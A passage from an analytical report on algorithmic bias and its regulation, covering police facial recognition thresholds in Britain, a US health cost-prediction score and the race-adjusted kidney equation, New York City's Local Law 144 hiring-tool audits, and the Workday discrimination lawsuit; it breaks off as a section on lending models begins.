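On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. Under its plan, an independent watchdog will oversee police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, and forces will have to use technology that has passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The government will write a binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction to stop it from using the technology. A separate code will cover businesses, including shops that use facial recognition.

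The announcement does not say who will set match thresholds. The government could fix them in the code, let the watchdog approve them or leave them to the police. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plan but asks who will decide whether individual uses of the technology are effective and acceptable, and how national standards will emerge. In mid-November, Webster was still waiting for the bill.

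For now, the police decide where to set the threshold. Their national council changed it for the national database, and Essex chose its own for live scanning. The Home Office intends a similar arrangement for the replacement software, made by Idemia. The department's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests on that software says that the evidence will inform the recommended settings, but that the police can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". The police treated the 2024 reversal in the same way.

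The laboratory found that the Idemia software can run accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. By November 2026 the Home Office was describing the software as "without bias", omitting the condition about settings. Months earlier, in a March letter to the home secretary titled *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked whether the police would have to keep to the unbiased settings, and how the Home Office was counting arrests that followed a false match. A duty to test software for bias would not by itself stop a force from passing the test at one threshold and operating at another.

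The replacement is not yet in general use. The Home Office had expected it to become operational in 2026 but now says forces can roll it out from 2027. The inspectorate's November report still described a biased algorithm.

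## Health care algorithms in the United States and the definition of need

American hospitals had to decide what counts as needing care. This was a more basic problem than the one British police faced, who argued about match thresholds but agreed on what a correct match was. One commercial score was built to predict the cost of a patient's care, and a widely used equation for kidney function gave a different result if the patient was Black. The score's developer had left race out, but critics said that both tools made Black patients look healthier than they were. The evidence for this is strong for the score and disputed for the equation.

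### A score that predicted cost well and illness badly

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply these scores to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as white, using records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

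The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the total cost of the patient's care the following year.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

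The first two rows show that the score was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The third row shows that, at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Both can be true because hospitals spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions.

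Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, and offers extra help to anyone whose predicted annual cost reaches $8,000. Even if every prediction is correct, a white patient qualifies with four conditions but a Black patient needs five. The error comes from treating cost as need, so predicting cost more accurately would not fix it.

Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference in spending, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes. Problems with transport, working hours and childcare make it harder for poorer patients to get care, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Many Black patients also distrust the health system, for good historical reasons. Black patients in the study had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis,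 as one would expect if they were often treated late.

The score would have passed a bias audit that tested it against its own target. In an audit of selection rates, it would even have appeared to favour Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63, well below the usual threshold of 0.8. But Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so a fair system would have selected Black patients even more often.

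Northpointe had also defended COMPAS as calibrated. The hospital researchers could check cost against diagnoses and blood tests, but nobody could check COMPAS's target, re-arrest, against a separate record of offending.

### What happened when illness replaced cost

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data to measure how much the target mattered. The models differed only in what they predicted, and none used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

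| Target | Black share of this group | Its share of all costs | Its share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Measuring need by illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients in line for extra help. However, the patients selected by illness accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those selected by cost, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

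A larger and more widely quoted figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions. It therefore shows the size of the disparity, while the 26.7% is closer to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

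The manufacturer had sensible reasons to predict cost. Insurance claims record it precisely, sicker people tend to cost more, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes do not reduce spending overall. They work mostly by preventing sudden deterioration, which is a reason to predict illness instead. Whoever picks the target decides which patients get a nurse, so this is a decision about fairness even if it looks technical, and developers make it before anyone compares error rates.

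A count of chronic conditions isn't a neutral measure of need either. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so their records may understate how ill they were. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests supported the main finding. Black patients had worse results for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

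Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% the researchers would have expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. British police also rely on human review to catch the software's mistakes, and this result suggests that reviewers who start from a score may change little.

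The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two groups then tried a prediction target that combined cost with health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build the improvement into a future version, but the study does not establish that hospitals ever received it.

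Obermeyer and colleagues do not describe patients helping to choose between cost, avoidable cost and illness. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, cite the case and recommend that developers work with the people their algorithms are likely to affect. They also propose that a rotating panel of experts and affected people investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions.

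### The race coefficient in the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly the body clears it. Laboratories instead estimate it from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a higher creatinine level gives a lower estimate.

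In 1999 researchers published an equation for estimating kidney function that multiplied the result for Black patients by about 1.2. They had found that Black Americans had more creatinine in their blood than white Americans with the same measured kidney function. *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers at the time saw the adjustment as an advance, because an earlier equation had relied on data from 249 white men. A 2009 equation lowered the multiplier to about 1.16.

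*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the 2009 equation raises estimated GFR for Black patients by 15.9%. Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the one who is not Black has an estimated GFR of 18. The Black patient's estimate is 18 × 1.159, or 20.9. Before dialysis, a patient needs a GFR below 20 to begin earning priority on the transplant waiting list, so only the patient who is not Black qualifies. The Black patient's unadjusted estimate would have to fall to about 17.2 before she qualified.

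Most American laboratories printed two results for each test, one for African Americans and one for everyone else, so any doctor could see the adjustment, and many objected. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* describes campaigns by clinicians and communities across many institutions and regions. Delgado et al. cite a 2020 article in which Grubbs urged colleagues to "stop playing the race card". Critics argued that race is a social category, that a single coefficient ignores the diversity of people classed as Black, and that higher estimates delayed referrals to specialists and for transplants. It was also unclear which result applied to a patient with one Black parent.

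Some hospitals dropped the coefficient on their own, so a patient's estimate could depend on where she had her blood tested.

### The task force and its patients

In summer 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, which represents patients and professionals, and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney doctors' professional body, set up a joint task force. *NKF and ASN form joint task force* (National Kidney Foundation, 2020) lists 14 members, most of them doctors and two of them patients. The leaders of the two organisations chose the co-chairs and the initial members, and the co-chairs then suggested adding patients. The members were unpaid and deliberated in confidence.

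The task force included people from both sides of the argument. Delgado and colleagues cite an article by one member, Nwamaka Eneanya, for the case against the coefficient, and one by co-chair Neil Powe for the worry that removing it could create new disparities. Powe also belonged to the group that developed the replacement equation, as Karen Titus reported in *CAP Today*. So did Lesley Inker, another member, who led the study behind it. Their expertise was relevant, but they had helped develop one of the equations the panel was choosing between.

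In January 2021 the task force held three public forums, one for students and trainees, one for clinicians and scientists, and one for patients, relatives and other members of the public. According to Titus, 450 people testified at the forums, in addition to 97 invited experts. Patient-centredness was one of six criteria for comparing the options, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The interim report's agreed statements included one that doctors should explain to patients how their estimate is calculated and what its limits are.

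Patients had two seats on the panel, a forum and a criterion, more than defendants in Broward County or claimants in Amsterdam had. But they had no veto, and the interim report does not identify any decision that changed because of what a patient said. The two organisations, rather than Black kidney patients as a group, also chose the patients on the panel.

The task force listed 26 possible approaches. Some American hospitals were already using one of them, which kept both results but relabelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". In September 2021, after ten months' work, the task force recommended that all laboratories immediately adopt a new creatinine equation fitted without race.

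### Accuracy without a race term

Suppose the old coefficient was right on average, and two typical patients both have a true GFR of 20. The Black patient has more creatinine, so her unadjusted estimate is 20/1.159, or 17.3. The task force considered versions of all four rules below.

| Rule | Estimate for a patient who is not Black | Estimate for a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.159 for Black patients only | 20.0 | 20.0 |
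| Multiply for nobody | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Multiply by 1.159 for everybody | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| Multiply by 1.08 for everybody | 21.6 | 18.6 |

No single multiplier gives the right answer for both patients. An equation fitted to everyone without using race will tend to give results like those in the last row, with estimates somewhat too low for Black patients and somewhat too high for others. As with the measures in the COMPAS dispute, the conflict comes from a difference between the groups in the data, and changing the formula only shifts error from one group to the other.

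Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping the coefficient. He says the old equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function, which is what most people would want from a fair test. He cites a projection that the new equation would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black, some of whom may be ill and miss treatment. Black patients could also be undertreated, because doctors use GFR to set drug doses, and an estimate that is too low may lead them to give too little of a drug or withhold it.

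The task force's evidence gives Williams some support. Its interim report found no difference in accuracy between Black and other patients under the 2009 equation, and said that nobody had conclusively traced disparities in kidney care to the coefficient. The accuracy finding is hard to reconcile with the common description of the old test as making Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were. If the adjustment was right on average, it did not inflate the typical Black patient's estimate.

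But the same report concluded that the reasons for the difference in creatinine are unknown, and a correction that works on average can be badly wrong for an individual. An estimate of kidney function that is too low leads to earlier referral and transplant listing, while one that is too high delays both. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure and less likely to get a transplant, so it is reasonable to think that delay does them more harm. On that view, the new equation is fairer even if it is less accurate for them. This depends on a judgement about which errors are worse, which the task force cannot make from statistics alone.

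Measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, would reduce the conflict because it can be used without a race term. In 2012, 91.5% of estimates from an equation combining it with creatinine were within 30% of the measured value, compared with 87.2% for creatinine alone. The combined equation still contained a small race coefficient of 1.08. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, but cost is one obstacle. At Medicare's 2020 rates, a cystatin C test cost $18.52 and a creatinine test $5.12. Adding a cystatin C test to all 250 million creatinine tests a year would cost about $4.6 billion.

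### Credit for lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates in 2022. It then tried to make up for the delays those estimates had caused. Under the *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, the organisation that operated the network, every kidney transplant programme had to look for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race-based estimates, and apply to have their waiting time corrected. Programmes had a year from January 2023 to finish, and had to notify all their candidates before and after the review. In a TikTok video that Good Morning America quoted, one patient said that her waiting time had started in April 2019 but would have started in 2015 under the new calculation.

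A study published in March 2026 measured the results up to June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The average wait is three to five years. Of these candidates, 7,484 had a transplant during the study period. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. White patients still had the highest rate.

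The rate for patients who were not Black did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who was not involved in the study, said this suggested that the policy had not harmed them. This result is encouraging, but a kidney given to someone who has moved up the list is not available to someone else. The total number of transplants was rising at the time, so other patients might have gained more without the policy. Whether that would have been fairer depends on whether the earlier queue was fair, which is part of the dispute about the coefficient.

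Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had no earlier test results because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, also suspects that some hospitals had more resources than others to search old records, often from other health systems. If so, some patients missed out because of where they were listed. In 2025 the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed monitoring whether programmes continue to meet the requirement (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Word In Black's *Ending Race-Based Test Helps Black Kidney Patients* (2026) reports that at least ten people have sued UNOS since 2023.

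Hospitals had to know which candidates were Black to correct their waiting times, so they still needed to record race after it was removed from the equation.

### Why only one of the two algorithms had a public campaign

Patients could hardly have campaigned against the cost score. Those passed over because of it would not have known it existed, and even a doctor who saw every score could not have noticed the bias without comparing thousands of patients. Finding the bias required the model's inputs, target and predictions, along with data on the patients' later health, a combination that outsiders rarely get. With those data, four researchers could identify both the problem and a remedy, but they could not make anyone adopt the remedy, so the outcome depended on the manufacturer's goodwill.

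The kidney coefficient was printed on laboratory reports, so clinicians and students could contest it without special access. The recommendation to replace it came 22 years after the first equation, but their challenge eventually reached professional bodies that could set a national standard and a transplant network that could enforce one. Thousands of patients regained waiting time. Obermeyer and colleagues mention no similar effort to find the patients whom the cost score had passed over.

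### Federal rules on clinical algorithms

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and simpler clinical algorithms. According to the Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use these tools.

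These provisions are still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The health department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list § 92.210, the section on decision support tools, among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the rest of the rule remains in effect.

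A hospital that wants to comply still has to decide what to look for. If it searches only for tools that use race as an input, it will find the old kidney equation but miss the cost score. It will also find no bias to mitigate if it checks the cost score only against patients' actual costs.

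## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, specifies which groups an auditor of hiring tools must compare and which fairness measure to use. The federal rule on clinical algorithms, by contrast, leaves hospitals to work out how to look for discrimination. Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. But the law sets no limit on the gap between groups, and employers largely decide whether it applies to them.

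### What an employer has to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or AI to score or classify applicants for a job or promotion, and they substantially assist or replace human discretion. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to a city office. Software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply isn't covered, because those people haven't applied yet.

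An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Under its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a material financial interest in either company. The department doesn't approve auditors.

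The auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, so the audit can show discrimination against Black women that separate comparisons by sex and by race would miss. The categories come from a form on which companies report the makeup of their workforce to the federal government.

Many tools give scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the overall median, which can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If 100 white and 100 Black people apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are white, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

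The auditor can use only the race applicants reported, not one guessed from their names, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city 10 business days' notice before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law attaches no consequences to the audit's result. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. An applicant who dislikes the figure can ask for a different selection process. The employer only has to offer one if another law requires it, for example because of a disability, so often the applicant's only real choice is not to apply.

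### The four-fifths rule

The law sets no pass mark, so people usually judge an audit by the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the usual term for disparate impact in employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may be able to defend its test by showing that it is relevant to the job, and one with a ratio of 0.9 can still lose a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues call the threshold fundamentally arbitrary, but employers and courts know it well from decades of use.

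A ratio takes no account of sample size. If an employer selects 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, the same as for 500 and 300 out of 1,000 each. The first gap could easily be luck. Federal practice, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore adds a test of statistical significance. It divides the gap between the two selection rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

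z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. The small employer's z is 0.9 and the large one's is 9.1. Local Law 144 has no such test, and the department leaves auditors to judge whether they have enough data.

The rule also compares selection rates rather than rejection rates. A tool that passes 98% of white applicants and 88% of Black applicants has an impact ratio of 0.90, which suggests a small disparity, but it rejects Black applicants six times as often as white applicants.

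### Who got what in the rulemaking

The city council left the details to the department, which proposed rules twice and invited comments each time before it settled the final version in April 2023. The biggest dispute was over what it means to "substantially assist" a decision, because this determines which employers have to do anything at all. Under the final rule, a tool counts if the employer does one of three things:

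- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from January 2023, contains opposing requests on this point. The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, wanted to keep only the first condition. It argued that AI helps employers avoid unconscious bias and that the rules would make them consider fewer candidates during a labour shortage. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, wanted the rule to cover every tool that gives substantial help. It warned that the exceptions "threaten to swallow" the law because employers would describe any algorithm as one factor among many. The firm also wanted the department to restore wording from its first draft that covered tools used to "modify"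 a conclusion.

The department kept all three conditions and left out "modify", so the Chamber failed to narrow the definition further in the last round. The final rule was still narrower than the first draft. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Groves and others which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool. The same research links lobbying to the absence of disability, pregnancy and age from the audits.

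The Chamber clearly lost on who may conduct an audit. It wanted to allow audits by anyone who had not used or developed the tool, which would have let a company's own staff do the work. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked for professional standards for auditors and for audits that went beyond impact ratios, but got neither. Specialists at Holistic AI, an audit firm, had proposed measures that take better account of where employers set their cut-off scores, but the department chose the median.

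The department was more accommodating to employers on data. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an association of large employers, asked whether a company with enough data of its own could still rely on results pooled from many companies. The department said yes, as long as the company contributes some data. The companies can be hiring for different kinds of jobs.

Black job seekers and others from racialised communities could comment like anyone else, but they had no veto, and the categories used to group them came from an existing federal form.

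### What employers published

In autumn 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. An outsider probably couldn't prove that most of the employers had broken the law. Nobody can tell from a missing audit whether an employer complied, because the employer might not use such tools or might have decided that its tool didn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, as Sanford Heisler Sharp had predicted. Nobody outside those companies can check whether they were right.

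The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. It seems more likely that employers with bad results kept them private than that the tools are this even-handed. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors in those interviews said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8.

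Such employers may be following legal advice. The maximum fine for a continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio would help the plaintiff.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 31 organisations. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, whereas the students' nine in 386 counts ratios. Those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, so as many as nine of the 13 could have contained a low ratio. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the employer's tool had selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths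 of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Many applicants do not state their race, and 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some people. To calculate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 55% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91, and another 100 applicants gave no race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 50 of 200, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.45. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.36. On this assumption, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. The researchers accept that the assumption is unrealistic. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a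 lot of uncertainty for an audit that reports a single number.

Employers used the 2% exemption for small groups to leave out a fifth of the impact ratios in the students' sample, mostly those for Indigenous groups. A ratio based on a handful of people would mean little, so the exemption is defensible for a single audit. But if every employer uses it, Indigenous applicants cannot find out how these tools treat them as a group.

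Some audits had almost no connection to real applicants. When an employer has too little data, the law lets the auditor use "test data" but sets no standard for that data. One auditor generated scores with a random number function, and another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

### How pooled results can hide a gap

Suppose two employers use the same tool for two different jobs.

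| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio, Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 30 of 300 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 400 (20%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants do worse than white applicants in both jobs, with ratios below the four-fifths threshold. In the pooled figures they do better than white applicants, whose ratio is 0.71. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most Black applicants applied for job A, where the tool selects a much larger share of applicants. A significance test on the pooled figures doesn't reveal the disadvantage within each job, because the pooled gap is significant (z = 2.6) but favours Black applicants. When the jobs are tested separately, the gap in job A is significant (z = 2.7), while the gap in job B could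 be due to chance (z = 0.9).

The result for job B shows why an employer might want to pool data. The employer's own figures are weak evidence because only seven Black applicants were selected, and a company using a tool for the first time has no figures. An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs separately will also find some large gaps by chance. But federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, because a high selection rate for one job doesn't help an applicant who is rejected for another.

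Bommasani and colleagues measured how much pooling hides in practice, using records of real decisions on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games that the vendor pymetrics designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already in the role from random people in its database. The models therefore scored applicants on how closely they resembled current staff, which may differ from how well they could do the job.

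Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths test, as pymetrics's own researchers had reported. The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, counted only impact ratios that were below 0.8 and statistically significant, and corrected for the many tests.

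| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The study's figures suggest that averaging mostly hid large gaps in some jobs by combining them with many jobs where the gap was small. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), study co-author Sarah Bana gives a different example, a hypothetical model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Strong opposite biases can't have cancelled out very often in the study, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

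The study covers one vendor, pymetrics, whose games may work differently from résumé screening, and its data end before New York City began enforcing Local Law 144. About 60% of applicants did not give their race. The researchers couldn't tell whether employers had a legitimate need for the models that disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. They don't yet know why the models were biased, according to Stanford (2026), and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each one. But the finding is a serious problem for the law, because the worked example in the city's rules seems to merge data from different positions and employers. An employer could follow that example and miss the gaps it is supposed to look for under federal guidelines.

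An impact ratio also can't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten. Rejections cluster because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and different models can weigh them similarly. Applying to more positions would help, since in a simulation with 495 models, 52 of them recommended even the least successful of 939 applicants.

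### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the way results were posted. The department had found the 32 companies through work by Cornell and ACLU researchers, so all of them had published something. The comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer protection complaints for other companies that the law might cover. The department did not routinely follow up such leads.

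The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread breaches. The point about resources is fair, but the lack of evidence is a weak defence, because a rejected applicant rarely learns that software rejected her, let alone that nobody had audited it.

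The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask the city's technology office for help. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to investigate all 17 possible breaches fully.

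The city now has more capacity to act. Sam Levine, formerly a senior federal consumer protection official, took over the department in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and worker protection, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. It is unclear whether any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described the city as moving from warnings about AI to a more concrete plan for regulating it.

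### Reassurance or grounds for a challenge

Critics call audits like these "audit washing" because they worry that an audit gives a tool the authority of an independent check even when the check was too weak to find much. In New York, for example, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software wasn't racist, although the law requires no such proof. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor whose dashboard showed every result in green based only on test data. They also found an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and that had never published a fail. The required calculations also don't measure whether a tool can identify good employees. A job seeker who would otherwise be suspicious of being judged by a game may trust it because someone has audited it.

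Wright and colleagues criticise the law harshly but see some value in publishing the audits. Employers have to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. Published numbers also give outsiders something to contest. The ACLU team could show how weak the audits were only because employers had published them, and the comptroller then used the same companies to test the department.

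So far the audits have mainly benefited researchers and lawyers. Trained students struggled to find them, and none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide what to do. Applicants also can't tell whether a tool's impact ratio of 0.85 is worse or much better than that of the company's human recruiters, because no law requires the company to publish the recruiters' ratio.

Employers have the most reason to hide the numbers that would be most useful for a challenge. Protecting them from lawsuits based on their published audits would encourage them to publish, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of publishing. Gerchick and colleagues propose a better approach, in which employers would have to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city would keep all the audits in one public place. The city could then see who had not filed, although it would still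 need a definition of a covered tool that employers couldn't evade.

### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 leaves open whether a disparity is illegal, but a court can decide that. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that companies using its screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. That ruling concerns who can be sued and does not decide whether the software discriminated. Other plaintiffs have since joined, and in June 2026 the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

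New York City's law puts the whole duty on employers, who usually can't inspect or change the models they rent. If the courts hold Workday responsible in the lawsuit against it, vendors will have a direct reason to fix their models, though Bana thinks the legal risk still lies with the company that hires. The lawsuit also gives rejected applicants a role they lacked in New York's rulemaking, since they choose what to complain about and can demand evidence that no employer would publish. But the judge decides which comparison to use to measure bias. Applicants who prove adverse impact could still lose, because an employer can argue that the test serves a real business need. Even so, private lawsuits like this one matter more now that the federal government is retreating from disparate impact enforcement.

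## Lending models and the American dispute over unequal outcomes

Upstart is an American company whose AI model helps banks and investors decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model for racial bias. New York City's hiring audits only measure gaps, but Relman Colfax also searched for a different model that would narrow them. The firm found one that was almost as accurate, but the two sides never agreed on whether it was accurate enough.

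The groups had some leverage over Upstart because federal law had long treated disparate impact, an unjustified unequal effect, as a form of lending discrimination. The federal government now wants to end liability for disparate impact.

### The complaint about colleges

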